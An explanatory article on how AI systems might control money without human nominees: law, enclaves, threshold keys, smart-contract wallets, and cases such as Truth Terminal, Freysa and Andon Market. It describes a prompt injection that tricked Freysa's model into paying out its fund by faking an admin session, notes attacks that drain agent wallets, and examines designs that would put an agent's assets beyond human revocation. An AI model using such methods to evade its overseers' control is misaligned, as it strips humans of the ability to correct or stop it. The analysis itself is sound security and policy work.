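# How AI systems might hold assets without a human nominee: self-custody, autonomous organizations and memberless companies

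## What does it mean for an AI system to hold assets without a human nominee?

An AI system can earn money but cannot own it, because current US law does not recognize AI systems as legal persons, meaning humans or entities that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Four states (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) have also banned AI personhood by statute, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). In the 2025 copyright case Thaler v. Perlmutter, a federal appeals court reasoned partly from the premise that machines cannot own property, as the law firm Finnegan reports. Anyone who wants an AI system to have the use of funds must therefore find another holder for them. The usual choice is a nominee, a person who holds assets or office in their own name on behalf of someone else. Lawyers and programmers have proposed three alternatives. The software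 might hold cryptographic keys itself. The funds might be held by a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group or treasury that runs on blockchain programs and usually on token votes. They might also be held by a company that has no members and is run by software.

A program that stores backup copies of customers' files online could charge a fee, rent disk space and computing time, and have money left over. The law professor Shawn Bayern used this example in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) to ask how software could run a business on its own account. It could not do so legally and conveniently with ordinary money, because banks have to verify who their customers are and the program is not a legal person. The account therefore goes in the name of a nominee, such as the programmer, a friend or a company. Using a company still leaves the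 program dependent on people, because shell companies and trusts need human directors or beneficiaries (*The Agent Economy*, 2026).

### The nominee problem

Nominees are common in company law. Chambers' *What happens when the company register does not tell the full story* describes the usual arrangement, in which the nominee appears on the register and holds legal title to the shares while the beneficial owner claims the economic benefit. It works as long as the nominee follows instructions, and it can fail in three ways.

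A nominee may turn against the owner. In a Cypriot case that Mondaq reports, a nominee shareholder refused to cooperate and left the beneficial owner "trapped". In 2017 a district court helped the owner by terminating the appointment of a law firm whose affiliates administered the company.

A nominee may also take the money. Legal Wires describes a suit by Daniel Fernandez against Edith Woi, his nominee director and shareholder in a Hong Kong company and a Singapore company. He alleged that she withdrew about US$1 million from the Singapore company's bank account without his knowledge.

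A state or a rival can find and physically coerce even a loyal nominee. The sentencing remarks in Southwark Crown Court's *Rex v Zhimin Qian and Seng Ling* (2025) show how little pressure that can take. Ling had been moving bitcoin for Qian, a fugitive from China. Police arrested him in Leeds in April 2024, and he gave them the PIN to his phone. That led to the seed words for one of Qian's wallets, a list from which anyone can rebuild the wallet's keys.

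Unlike Fernandez and the Cypriot owner, an AI system could not even go to court. Nevis FSRC's *Revisions to Recommendation 24 Part 4 Nominee Arrangements* (2024), guidance from a Caribbean financial regulator, defines the "nominator" who instructs a nominee as an individual or a legal person. Software is neither, so a nominee who holds money for software has no duty to it that a judge would enforce.

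Some people have nonetheless proposed human nominees for AI systems. The forum post *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes an AI company that wants safe and useful work from its models and signs contracts with named people, including AI researchers and philosophers. If the models comply, the company pays these people, who have each promised the AIs to spend the money as the AIs ask. Only the contracts with the company are enforceable, so the post suggests letting the AIs say whom they trust and spreading the money over several people, preferably in several countries. This limits what one dishonest nominee can do, but the AIs still depend on human nominees. One commenter on the post had come to think that most of the credibility would come from particular people's habit of keeping promises, and little from legal or cryptographic mechanisms. This is a fair challenge to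 the search for substitutes for nominees, because a well-chosen human may be more reliable than an untested mechanism.

Human nominees can also die, lose interest or disappear. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers two simpler alternatives to personhood, a designated human owner for every AI or a designated guardian, and finds that both fail when no human sponsor can be identified. The direct solution would be to change the law. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue for giving AIs the basic private-law rights to make contracts, hold property and sue, which corporations already have. The four state bans move the law in the opposite direction, which is why people are interested in the workarounds.

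### Keys and ledgers

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together, with none of them in charge. Assets are recorded at addresses, and each ordinary address has a private key, a secret number that authorizes transfers from it. To pay someone, a program writes a message with the amount and the recipient's address, and signs it with the private key. Computers on the network check the signature and add the payment to the record.

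The hard part is stopping someone from sending the same coin to two people. Bitcoin has computers compete for the right to add the next batch of payments to the record by using computing power on an otherwise useless task. If two versions of the record conflict, the network accepts the one with the most computing power behind it. Everybody can then see which payment counted without a bank having to decide.

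*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) defines "owning" a bitcoin, in the technical sense, as being the recipient address in a correctly signed message on the Bitcoin blockchain. Any person or program that knows the key can sign the next message without giving a name. Keeping one's own key, instead of leaving it with a bank or an exchange, is called self-custody. Its weakness is that a thief who copies the key has the same power as the original holder.

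Some blockchains also run smart contracts, programs that can hold assets and release them by rule, for instance only when two out of three named keys have signed. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) stresses that once such a program is deployed, nobody can recall it, not even its developers. However, developers can build in a special key that lets whoever holds it change or pause the program.

### Control, title and use

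An ordinary bank account usually provides control, title and use together, so they are easy to confuse. Control is the practical power to move an asset, whoever owns it in law. Title is ownership that a court will recognize and enforce. Use is the ability to spend the asset in the ordinary economy, on rent, wages or electricity. If the backup program has the only copy of the key to its bitcoin, it has control. But it has no title, because it is not a legal person, and it cannot pay a landlord who wants dollars.

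Qian's case shows that even a human can control an asset without having good title to it or being able to use it easily. When she reached Britain in September 2017, she had almost complete control of about 70,000 bitcoin, held in four wallets and worth around £305 million. She had no good title to them because they came from an investment fraud that had drawn in more than 128,000 people. She also had daily difficulty using them. She and her helper Jian Wen tried to buy London properties priced at £4.5 million, £12.5 million and £23.5 million. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Professional money launderer is ordered to payback over £5 million* (2026), they had trouble converting enough bitcoin into cash and answering the "know your customer" questions that anti-money-laundering rules require.

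Qian spent a good deal on travel, jewellery and eventually two properties in Dubai, but other people fronted the transactions. Wen dealt with the professionals on the property deals. Ling later changed bitcoin into several currencies and arranged homes rented in third parties' names. Qian's control of the bitcoin also failed in the end. Police took one laptop wallet from a safe deposit box in 2018. In February 2024 another wallet, dormant for five years, sent 8.2 bitcoin to an exchange account in Ling's name, and the transfer led police to both Ling and Qian. The parallel is imperfect because a lawful program would not have Qian's criminal history, but it would face the same identity questions without even a false passport.

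Legislators have begun to link control of an asset more closely to legal title, but only for persons. Under the Scottish Parliament's *Digital Assets (Scotland) Act 2026*, in force since July 2026, a person controls a digital asset if they can initiate a transfer of it, and a person with control is presumed to own it unless someone shows otherwise. This presumption does not help software, but it might greatly help a human who can also move the coins. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that the narrower Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, in England and Wales, allows a thing to be property even if it fits neither of the two traditional categories, which are things in possession (physical objects) and things in action (rights that exist through legal enforcement, such as debts). Crypto tokens can therefore be property, but the Act does not settle who owns them.

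The most likely claimant to an AI's assets is whoever owns the AI. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) considers a hypothetical in which a company's AI breaks away, sets up its own entity and sells medical diagnostic software. The paper concludes that the proceeds essentially belong to the parent company, insofar as the software's value depends on the parent's patents. The case would be harder if the AI had earned its money without anyone else's patents.

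One way to supply the missing legal title is to have a legal person own the money that the software controls. The law treats organizations as individuals for many purposes, so a company can own a warehouse or sue a supplier. The most relevant form here is the limited liability company (LLC), a US entity whose owners are called members. Its internal rules come largely from a contract called the operating agreement, which gives its founders unusual freedom to decide who or what makes the decisions. If an LLC owns the backup program's bitcoin, a court can recognize the LLC as the owner. But human members can change their minds, which brings back the nominee problem in another form, so Bayern proposed an LLC with no members.

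### What a wallet adds

That legal idea rested on an observation about technology. Software was moving large sums long before Bitcoin, especially in automated trading. But as Bayern pointed out, it used accounts registered to individuals or companies, so nobody thought of the software as owning anything. Bitcoin requires no registered account or customer check, so the backup program could take payment from anyone online, buy its own disk space and determine how much to buy. Bayern already considered this a relatively minor engineering challenge in 2014, and he extended the idea to a network of vending machines whose software pays people to restock them.

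Bayern himself set out most of the qualifications to this claim. Customers must be willing to pay in bitcoin and suppliers to accept it. Bitcoin is not strictly necessary, since a bank could in principle identify account holders by passcode alone if the law allowed it. A court might also enforce a judgment against the program by accessing the machine it runs on and seizing the keys. When Bayern wrote that software could control wealth "in its own right", he meant it functionally. In the terms used here, he had shown how software could control assets, and use them as far as the bitcoin economy allows.

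According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, AI agents now receive income in their own wallets and spend it on the computing and storage that keep them running, while the person who deployed the agent holds the owner keys and collects the surplus. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls the standard wallet, in which whoever holds the key has unilateral control, a poor fit for autonomous agents. It recommends spending caps, lists of approved counterparties, emergency revocation and human approval above set thresholds. There are good safety reasons for all of these, but they leave final control of the assets with the person who can revoke the agent's access.

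Allen and colleagues list the "autonomous" agent wallet among the misconceptions of their field. They separate two meanings of autonomy. An agent has intelligence autonomy if it acts on its own perception and learning instead of following fixed rules, and execution autonomy if outsiders cannot tamper with it, censor it or shut it down. A wallet provides neither, and whoever runs the servers can still switch the agent off. The wallet provides only automation, which lets the agent trade and pay without a human approving each step, and centralized payment systems can offer that too.

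The survey by Allen and colleagues is compatible with Bayern's essay, because Bayern removed the need for a bank customer, while the survey concerns the owner of the computer. That owner may be able to do more than shut the computer down. If the key sits in ordinary memory, an owner who can read the memory can copy the key and take the coins, just as a dishonest nominee could. If the owner cannot read the key but wipes the only copy, nobody can ever move the coins. Whether engineers can keep the owner from accessing the key is a separate question about how software stores its keys. The survey treats agents that nobody can shut down as a real future danger, but it objects to the belief that a wallet alone produces one.

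An agent's control also depends on which asset it holds. Allen and colleagues find that the new payment protocols for agents run overwhelmingly on stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Circle and Tether, which issue two of the largest stablecoins, can freeze tokens and do so at the request of sanctions authorities. An agent could therefore lose the use of its stablecoins even if its key is secure.

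For any of the proposed arrangements, it is therefore more useful to ask who can still refuse the AI system's transactions, seize its assets, stop it or dissolve it than to ask whether it "has" money. For the backup program with a plain bitcoin wallet, an exchange can refuse to turn its coins into dollars, a thief or a court officer who gets into the machine can seize the key, and the data center can stop the program by cutting the power. Nobody can dissolve it, because it has no company. If it is given a company to supply the title it lacks, a court or a state registry may gain the power to dissolve that company.

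## Can software hold a cryptographic key that no person can use?

Software can hold a private key that no person has ever seen, but in each of the main designs some people can still stop the software, outvote it or change what it signs. The first difficulty is that a computer's owner can ordinarily copy a key from its memory. Bayern's backup program, for example, runs on a rented server. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a post on a research forum for the Ethereum blockchain, describes the same problem for trading agents. A large model needs a powerful remote machine, which may be run or taken over by an attacker, and the money has to stay safe even then. The post assumes that a user gives the agent its key and therefore knows it. For an AI system without a nominee, the key must be hidden from the user too.

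A private key is a very large random number. A program can easily calculate a public key from it, but reversing the calculation is thought to be infeasible. The blockchain address comes from the public key, which the network also uses to check signatures.

### A key made inside the processor

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a processor designed to keep code and secrets hidden from the machine's operator. Intel sells versions called SGX and TDX, and AMD sells one called SEV-SNP. The processor isolates the enclave by encrypting its memory and blocking the operating system and other programs from reading it. An administrator who copies that memory gets only scrambled data.

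The backup program could start up inside an enclave, draw a random number from the processor and use it as its private key. It would then calculate and publish its address. The key would be lost the next time the machine restarted, so the program also needs sealed storage. For this, the processor derives a second key from a secret built into the chip and a fingerprint of the program's code. The program encrypts its private key with this second key and saves the result to an ordinary disk. Only the same chip running the same code can decrypt the file, so the machine's owner can delete it but cannot read it.

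Remote attestation lets outsiders check that the key for an address is held in an enclave, which a fraudster could otherwise falsely claim. The processor computes the fingerprint of the code in the enclave, puts it in a report together with the program's address, and signs the report with a key that the chip maker has certified. A customer checks the certificate and compares the fingerprint with one computed from the published source code. If the fingerprints match, the customer knows that the address belongs to that code, running in a genuine enclave. If the code also contains no instruction that exports the key, nobody should have a copy.

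This arrangement still depends on the chip maker, because every attestation relies on its certificates. The chip maker could certify a fake enclave, or a government could order it to. The machine's host, which for most renters is a cloud provider, can cut the power, block the network connection or delete the sealed file. If the enclave works as designed, the host can freeze or destroy the money but cannot take it.

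The developer may have more power than either. If the sealed file opens only for one exact fingerprint, even a small bug fix locks the program out of its own wallet. Developers can avoid this by sealing the file to their signature instead, so that any later version they sign can open it. But a later version could export the key, so the developer would effectively be a nominee.

There is a similar gap for the AI model itself, because the fingerprint covers only what runs inside the enclave. If the model is too large for that, the enclave may hold a short program that sends questions to a model elsewhere and signs the transactions that come back. Attestation would cover only the short program, so customers could not use it to verify the model. The company serving the model could change its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and so choose the transactions without access to the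 key. Running the whole agent inside the enclave closes this gap, although *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets* warns that code can run more slowly there.

In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on enclaves, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. The attacks required physical access to the machine but only inexpensive equipment, and together they defeated widely used server enclaves from both Intel and AMD. Some of the researchers also extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. Someone with such a key can produce a valid report for code that is not running in an enclave. Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

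That answer is reasonable for a hospital that rents space in a guarded data center and worries mainly about hackers and other tenants. It is much less reassuring for an AI system without a nominee, because the enclave was supposed to keep out the person with physical access to the machine. The system could rent from a large cloud company, which has a reputation to protect and whose technicians probably do not know which machine holds a valuable wallet. But it would then depend on the company's honesty, much as it would on a nominee's.

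One commenter on the forum post had argued that enclaves protect the integrity of a computation better than its secrecy, because anyone who can tamper with the code can extract the secret, but not vice versa. The 2025 attacks weaken the claim that extracting a secret leaves integrity intact, because an attestation key is itself a secret, and whoever extracts it can fake the evidence of integrity.

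### Splitting the key

Threshold signatures avoid reliance on a single machine. Several parties each hold a share of the key, and a set number of them can sign together without any of them holding the whole key. The technique builds on secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In its simplest form, secret sharing uses the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

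Suppose that the private key is 7 and that all arithmetic wraps around at 11, in the way that hours wrap around at 12. Only the remainder after division by 11 counts. (Real keys run to as many as 78 digits.) Choose a slope at random from 0 to 10, say 3, and draw the line 7 + 3x. The three shares are the heights of the line at x = 1, 2 and 3:

- Share 1 is 7 + 3 = 10.
- Share 2 is 7 + 6 = 13, which wraps around to 2.
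- Share 3 is 7 + 9 = 16, which wraps around to 5.

The key is the height of the line at x = 0, and any two holders can work it out. The line goes from 10 to 2 between shares 1 and 2, a change of −8, which wraps around to 3. One step back from 10 gives 10 − 3 = 7. The line also rises by 3 between shares 2 and 3, and two steps back from 2 give 2 − 6 = −4, which wraps around to 7.

Someone with just share 1 knows only that the line has height 10 at x = 1. If the key were 0, the slope would have to be 10; if it were 1, the slope would have to be 9, and so on through all eleven possible keys. Each key fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely, so the holder can't rule out any key, even with a faster computer.

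If two holders rebuilt the key this way, the full key would appear on somebody's machine, and that machine's owner could copy it. A threshold signature avoids this by combining partial signatures instead. Bitcoin accepts Schnorr signatures, whose main component is r + c × key, where r is a fresh random number and c is a number that anyone can calculate from the transaction and other public data. On the line above, the key equals 2 × share 1 − share 2, so each holder can calculate part of the sum privately.

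Let c be 4. The first holder picks the random number 5 and calculates 5 + 4 × 2 × 10 = 85, which wraps around to 8. The second picks 9 and calculates 9 − 4 × 2 = 1. They publish 8 and 1, which add up to 9. One person with the whole key, 7, and the combined random number, 5 + 9 = 14, would calculate 14 + 4 × 7 = 42, which also wraps around to 9. The random numbers mask the shares, so neither holder learns the other's. Practical protocols such as FROST add protection against cheating. With ECDSA, another type of signature that Bitcoin and Ethereum wallets use, the holders cannot simply add their results like this and need a longer procedure.

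In the forum post's version, the user splits the key and sends each share to a different machine running a copy of the agent. The machines agree on a transaction and sign it together. The money is safe as long as most of the machines are, but the user once held the whole key and may have kept a copy. Distributed key generation avoids this problem. Each machine draws a random line and sends every other machine one point on it, then adds up the points it has. The totals lie on a new line, and the key is the height at which that line crosses the vertical axis. No machine has ever calculated that height.

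How much independence this gives an AI system depends on who holds the other shares. If the backup program has one share of three, and its developer and a wallet company have the other two, they are joint nominees, because they can spend the money without the program and it can't spend anything without one of them. If the program keeps two shares on two rented servers, the person with the third share can do nothing alone, but the hosts of the two servers could steal the money together. If one cloud provider hosts all three shares in ordinary memory, the split protects the money from outside hackers but not from the provider.

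*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, describes the purpose of threshold signing as reducing the danger from a single stolen key. This is a more modest aim than independence from people, and threshold signing achieves it well. Nobody can revoke a stolen key the way they could a password, so it makes sense not to keep the whole key in one place.

### A wallet with rules

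A smart contract wallet has no private key of its own, and its code determines which instructions it accepts. Algithami cites the Ethereum standard ERC-4337, which separates the authority to make a transaction from ownership of a key.

The backup program's wallet might let the program's key send up to $100 a day, and only to addresses on a list of storage sellers. A larger payment would wait 48 hours, during which any of three guardians could cancel it. Two guardians together could replace the program's key.

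To pay for disk space, the program signs a request and sends it to the wallet. The computers on the network run the wallet's code, which checks the signature, the recipient and the amount already spent that day. The money moves only if the request passes every check. A thief who copied the program's key could waste $100 a day on storage, and could take more only if the guardians failed to act during the delay.

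The guardians are people, or software that people run, and two of them acting together could replace the program's key with their own. If the wallet has an admin key, its holder can change the rules and is in practice the owner. Without an admin key, nobody can correct an error in the wallet's code. A dollar limit on a wallet that holds ether also needs a source of prices, and whoever supplies a false price can loosen the limit.

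Cloud companies offer a more conventional way to enforce rules. A reply to the forum post recommends Amazon's key services, which let an agent request a signature without seeing the key. The user can also restrict where and with whom the agent deals. This is probably the sensible choice for a business that wants an agent to pay its bills, but it does not help an AI system without a nominee, because somebody has to own the cloud account and set the permissions.

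Another proposal comes closer to removing people from the decision to pay. The server that runs the agent can use a type of cryptographic proof called a SNARK to show that a transaction came from one exact program, and checking the proof takes far less work than running the program again. In the original post, the user's phone keeps the private key, checks the proof and signs, so a person still has the key. A reply to the post suggests that a smart contract wallet could check the proof instead. There would then be no private key to steal or copy, and the wallet would accept only transactions from one fixed program.

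Such proofs take a lot of computation. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets* calls them highly challenging to generate for the most advanced models, though practical for simple agents or for part of an agent's logic. The reply that suggested the smart contract wallet also proposes a check that needs less computation, in which operators put down deposits, report what the agent decided and lose their deposits if a majority or a later proof contradicts them. The safety of the money then depends on a majority of the operators being honest. None of these checks covers what the agent reads, so a host who gives it a forged invoice can still get a valid proof that the agent decided to pay.

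The same post mentions indistinguishability obfuscation, which would scramble a program so that it could contain its own private key without anyone being able to find it. This would remove the need for a special chip. The technique currently takes far too much computing power and memory for most practical purposes. Even if it needed much less of both, the host could run the scrambled program on any input and keep the signatures it produced.

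### Recovery or independence

If nobody else can use a key, nobody else can restore it. For example, if the backup program seals its key to one chip and the chip burns out, the money can never be moved. The program could copy the key to enclaves on other machines, after checking by attestation that they run the same code. But every extra copy gives another host the chance to attack an enclave physically, and a single successful attack would expose the key.

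If a threshold signature needs t of n holders, any t of them can steal the money, and any n − t + 1 can freeze it by refusing to sign or losing their shares. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so with a fixed number of holders, making theft harder makes freezing easier. When two of three holders must sign, two can steal the money and two can freeze it. When all three must sign, theft takes all three, but losing one share freezes the money permanently. The designer can raise both numbers only by adding holders, which helps only if the holders are independent of each other.

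In a smart contract wallet, the designer can postpone the choice. For example, the guardians might be able to replace the program's key only if the program has signed nothing for a year. This protects against hardware failure and gives the guardians no power while the program is active. But a host working with the guardians could switch the program off and wait out the year. Backups on several continents would make the program harder to keep offline that long, but somebody has to keep paying for the machines.

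Human nominees can also die or disappear, but a court can appoint someone to deal with a dead person's estate. No court can recover a key whose only copy was in a chip that has burned out, so the strongest version of self-custody replaces the risk of theft with a risk of permanent loss. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how likely each is. An AI system with a reliable developer might well be better off letting the developer hold a recovery share.

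### Tricking the agent into signing

A thief who can trick the agent into using the key does not need to steal it. Language models take in instructions and information as the same kind of text, so an attacker can plant instructions in a web page, a message or the output of a tool. This is called prompt injection. In *SoK*, a survey of security for agents that trade and pay, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe it as a way to cause unauthorized token transfers through the model's reasoning. They also describe malicious software add-ons that drain an agent's wallet.

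The survey's main result is a list of 12 ways a failure in one part of such a system can harm another. To find them, Mao and colleagues divided the systems into layers, such as reasoning, tools, custody and settlement. For each pair of layers, they asked whether an attacker who controlled the first could bypass the second's defenses and do damage there. They drew on 142 academic papers, protocol documents and industry reports.

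The evidence for the 12 routes is uneven. Confirmed incidents, working demonstrations or experiments support some of them, but Mao and colleagues mark three as more speculative because few published works support them directly. The list is therefore more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does.

Such errors are more serious on a blockchain than elsewhere, according to Algithami's survey. A program that gets a wrong answer from a weather service can query it again, but nobody can reverse a final blockchain payment. The survey warns that a manipulated agent could empty a wallet before a human could intervene. On public networks, traders can also see pending transactions and profit by placing their own orders around the agent's, so an agent can lose money even when it signs exactly what it intended.

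Enclaves do not prevent this kind of theft. If planted text causes the backup program to pay a thief, attestation will correctly confirm that the right code signed the payment. Threshold signatures may not help much either, because every machine in the forum post's design runs a copy of the same agent, and copies that read the same planted text are likely to make the same mistake. Giving the key shares to different models with different sources of information would probably be safer, but those models would also disagree more often about legitimate payments.

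Spending rules work better because they do not depend on the agent's judgment. Under the rules above, a manipulated program could lose at most $100 a day, and only to storage sellers. Requiring human approval for large payments would add protection but make the agent less independent. Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy, from agents that only give advice to agents that manage money with no human check on individual transactions. Moving an agent to a lower level gives a person the chance to stop a theft, but that person can also block payments that the agent has good reason to make.

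### The December 2026 findings

Enclaves, threshold signatures and the keys that control a smart contract wallet all rely on the assumption that nobody can calculate a private key from its public key. Anyone who could do this would not need to break into the enclave, bribe the people holding the key shares or trick the agent.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The weaknesses are as old as the methods themselves, because they lie in the mathematics. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They are withholding their methods and plan to move their own systems to the new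 standards by the first half of 2027. They named no algorithms, so it is unknown whether the weaknesses affect wallet signatures.

Some public hints came three days earlier, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reports that the agency asked operators to flag most elliptic-curve cryptography, the family that secures most crypto wallets. The agency did not say that anyone had broken an algorithm.

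The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026) goes further in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferring that 256-bit elliptic curves such as P-256 and Curve25519 are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He argues that the NSA's list leaves out two larger curves and the older method RSA, and that an AI company's discovery points to an attack that runs on ordinary computers. Bitcoin and Ethereum wallets use a different 256-bit curve, secp256k1, so his inference does not cover them directly, though it would be worrying for them if correct.

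The NSA usually recommends only one algorithm from each family, so an algorithm's absence from its list does not by itself make the algorithm insecure, as the security developer Matthew Garrett (2026) notes in *What do we do with keys?*. The blogger behind int08h (2026), in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, agrees with Valsorda about P-256 but has "no idea" how serious the weakness is, since no public paper explains it. The blogger also asks whether the weakness extends to FROST, the threshold protocol, which is still unknown.

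The newest information is somewhat reassuring for wallets. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the foundation said on December 6 that today's computers can attack a cryptographic system used by privacy apps such as Tornado Cash, but that the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets are safe. The foundation urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their funds, and its willingness to give that advice lends some credibility to its claim that ordinary wallets are safe. But Anthropic and OpenAI have not said which algorithms their statement refers to, so nobody can tell from it whether the foundation is describing the same weakness.

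The warning may matter more for wallets that check proofs. Tornado Cash relies on Groth16, a compact kind of SNARK, and one reply to the forum post suggests using it to verify AI agents. Groth16 uses pairing-based cryptography, which is also on the NSA's list. If the pairings are the vulnerable part, an attacker might be able to forge proofs that an agent had authorized a payment. Attestation could have a similar problem, since Intel's processors sign their reports using P-256. If Valsorda is right about that curve, an attacker might eventually be able to forge reports without physical access to any machine. AMD's processors use the larger P-384, which he thinks might be acceptable as a stopgap.

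Stone (2026) reports in *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?* that Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation warned in early October that AI might break wallet signatures, in the worst case within months. Yehuda Lindell, head of cryptography at the exchange Coinbase, answered that there was "no evidence whatsoever" of any weakening. Lindell replied before the December announcements, so he was not judging them.

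Stone also cites an estimate that about 31% of all bitcoin sits at addresses whose public keys are already visible. Many addresses show only a scrambled form of the public key until their owner first spends from them, which gives an attacker less information. An agent that pays repeatedly from one address loses that protection with its first payment.

If wallets need a new type of signature, a human owner can move the coins to a new address. If only a program holds the key, nobody can do this on its behalf. Its code must already include a way to adopt the new signatures. Otherwise, someone such as the developer must be able to change the code to rescue the money, and that person could also take it.

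## Who stood behind the AI agents that have held money so far?

A person or a company stood behind the money in every well-documented case. Some approved transactions one by one, while others signed a lease or gave their name once and then mostly left the agent alone. The closest exception is a 2024 experiment that locked an agent's passwords in an enclave, but it had a timer to return them to the developers.

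### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that posts on X. Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher from Wellington, New Zealand, created it in 2024. That July the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen asked it about its goals and financial needs. According to IBM's *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight*, the bot supplied a wallet address, and Andreessen sent a one-time grant of $50,000 in bitcoin. The blockchain analytics firm Arkham (2024) wrote that the bot blurred the line between a script and "an active economic participant".

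But the bot could not spend the grant. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* says that it could only generate text, not trade or create tokens, and quotes Ayrey's statement that he managed the wallet himself. In an interview, Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he said that he selects among branches of the bot's output, and that the bot had persuaded him to act on its behalf. Unlike an ordinary nominee, Ayrey helped produce his own instructions, so an outsider could not easily tell how far they differed from what he wanted himself.

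Most of the later money came as gifts of "memecoins", tokens based on internet jokes. The bot's posts about a mock religion led to the launch of a token called GOAT, which the bot promoted but did not create. GOAT's market value passed $400 million. The bot's wallet held 1.93 million GOAT tokens, and IQ.wiki put its holdings at more than $832,000. Other projects then sent their own tokens to the wallet for publicity. CryptoRank later counted more than 500 kinds, worth $43 million on paper, but noted that nobody could readily sell them without essentially killing the projects. The $43 million is therefore a poor guide to what the bot, or Ayrey, could have spent.

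Ayrey promised to transfer the wallet to a trust or similar legal entity, and to leave the holdings alone until a transparent process existed for governing them. By October 2025 he was building a non-profit foundation around the bot. According to Telegrafi's *A guy who made millions from cryptocurrencies*, a translation of a BBC feature, the foundation is meant to provide a safe and accountable framework for the bot's autonomy until governments grant AI systems legal rights. Ayrey has also sold some of the tokens. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* reports a private sale on condition that the tokens be "held responsibly".

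A foundation, unlike the bot, could hold legal title to the tokens. The money would also depend less on Ayrey's health and honesty. But the people running the foundation would decide what counts as the bot's wishes.

### Freysa and the locked account

CryptoRank concluded from the Fartcoin sale that humans control the wallets of all AI agents. That conclusion was too broad, since two other experiments in late 2024 had tried to keep humans from making the decision or holding the passwords.

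Freysa was a game that anonymous developers launched in November 2024. A language model guarded a prize fund, with instructions never to approve a transfer. Anyone could pay to send it a message, and whoever talked it into paying would win the whole fund. The price started at about $10 and rose slightly with each message, reaching roughly $450. Most of each fee went into the fund, and the developers kept a share.

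The first 481 messages failed. The 482nd, from a player called p0pular.eth, won about $47,000. The model had two functions, one to approve a transfer and one to reject it. The player imitated the start of a new administrator session, told the model that the approval function was for money coming into the fund, and then offered to contribute $100. The model accepted by calling the approval function, which paid out the entire fund.

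The player never needed a private key, because the model had real authority over the money and the player exploited that authority. The developers had authority too, because they wrote the instructions and ran the software that linked the model to the fund. They could have changed or stopped that software during the game. They ran further rounds, including one in which players had to get Freysa to say "I love you", and later turned to other AI software.

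In a similar case involving ordinary goods, *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated an AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The people running the experiment bore the loss, which was only in the hundreds of dollars.

In October 2024, the AI developer Nous Research and Flashbots, a research group that works on Ethereum, tried to create an agent that could provably post on X without human interference. Anyone who runs a chatbot's social media account can normally log in and write the posts. To prevent this, software inside an enclave changed the passwords of the agent's X account, @tee_hee_he, and its email account to random ones that no person had seen. Both passwords were changed because whoever controls the email account can usually reset the X password. The enclave also generated the private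 key of an Ethereum wallet.

While the arrangement lasted, the developers could not simply copy the key or log in and post. This gave the agent considerably more independence than Truth Terminal had. But the language model ran outside the enclave, so the company serving it could in principle have influenced what the agent wrote. X could suspend the account, and whoever operated the machine could turn it off. The developers had also programmed the enclave to release the passwords to them after a set time, because a fault might otherwise have locked everyone out permanently.

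The lock was therefore temporary by design. The developers published the code, so anyone can repeat the experiment, but a repeat would deserve less trust after the 2025 attacks on enclaves. The wallet was a minor part of the project, and nobody has shown that the same arrangement would stay secure if it held enough money to be worth attacking.

### Andon Market

The best-documented case from 2026 is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop opened in April by Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI agents behave in real businesses. The manager is Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and instructed to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hours, commissioned a mural, and interviewed and hired staff by phone.

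Andon Labs signed the shop's lease because Luna could not, so the company will still owe the rent if the shop fails. "We did have to sign the lease," co-founder Lukas Petersson told *USA Today* (quoted in Moneywise, *‘It feels dystopian’: Can Luna do it better than a human?*). The rent is around $7,500 a month (Leib, 2026, *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*), or about $270,000 over three years, while Luna's whole budget was $100,000. Even if the law had allowed software to sign, a landlord would have had little reason to accept that budget as security.

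The founders also supplied the money. They put the $100,000 in a bank account and gave Luna a debit card, according to *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*. *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's blog, lists the account among the tools Luna can use. Luna has the access of an employee with a company card, which gives it no title to the balance. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna called itself the shop's owner but also said that Andon Labs Inc. fully owns the shop. Only the second answer can be legally correct, so the account almost certainly belongs to Andon Labs too.

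The company also legally employs the staff. It guarantees their pay, and said in its launch post that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone, adding "For now" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

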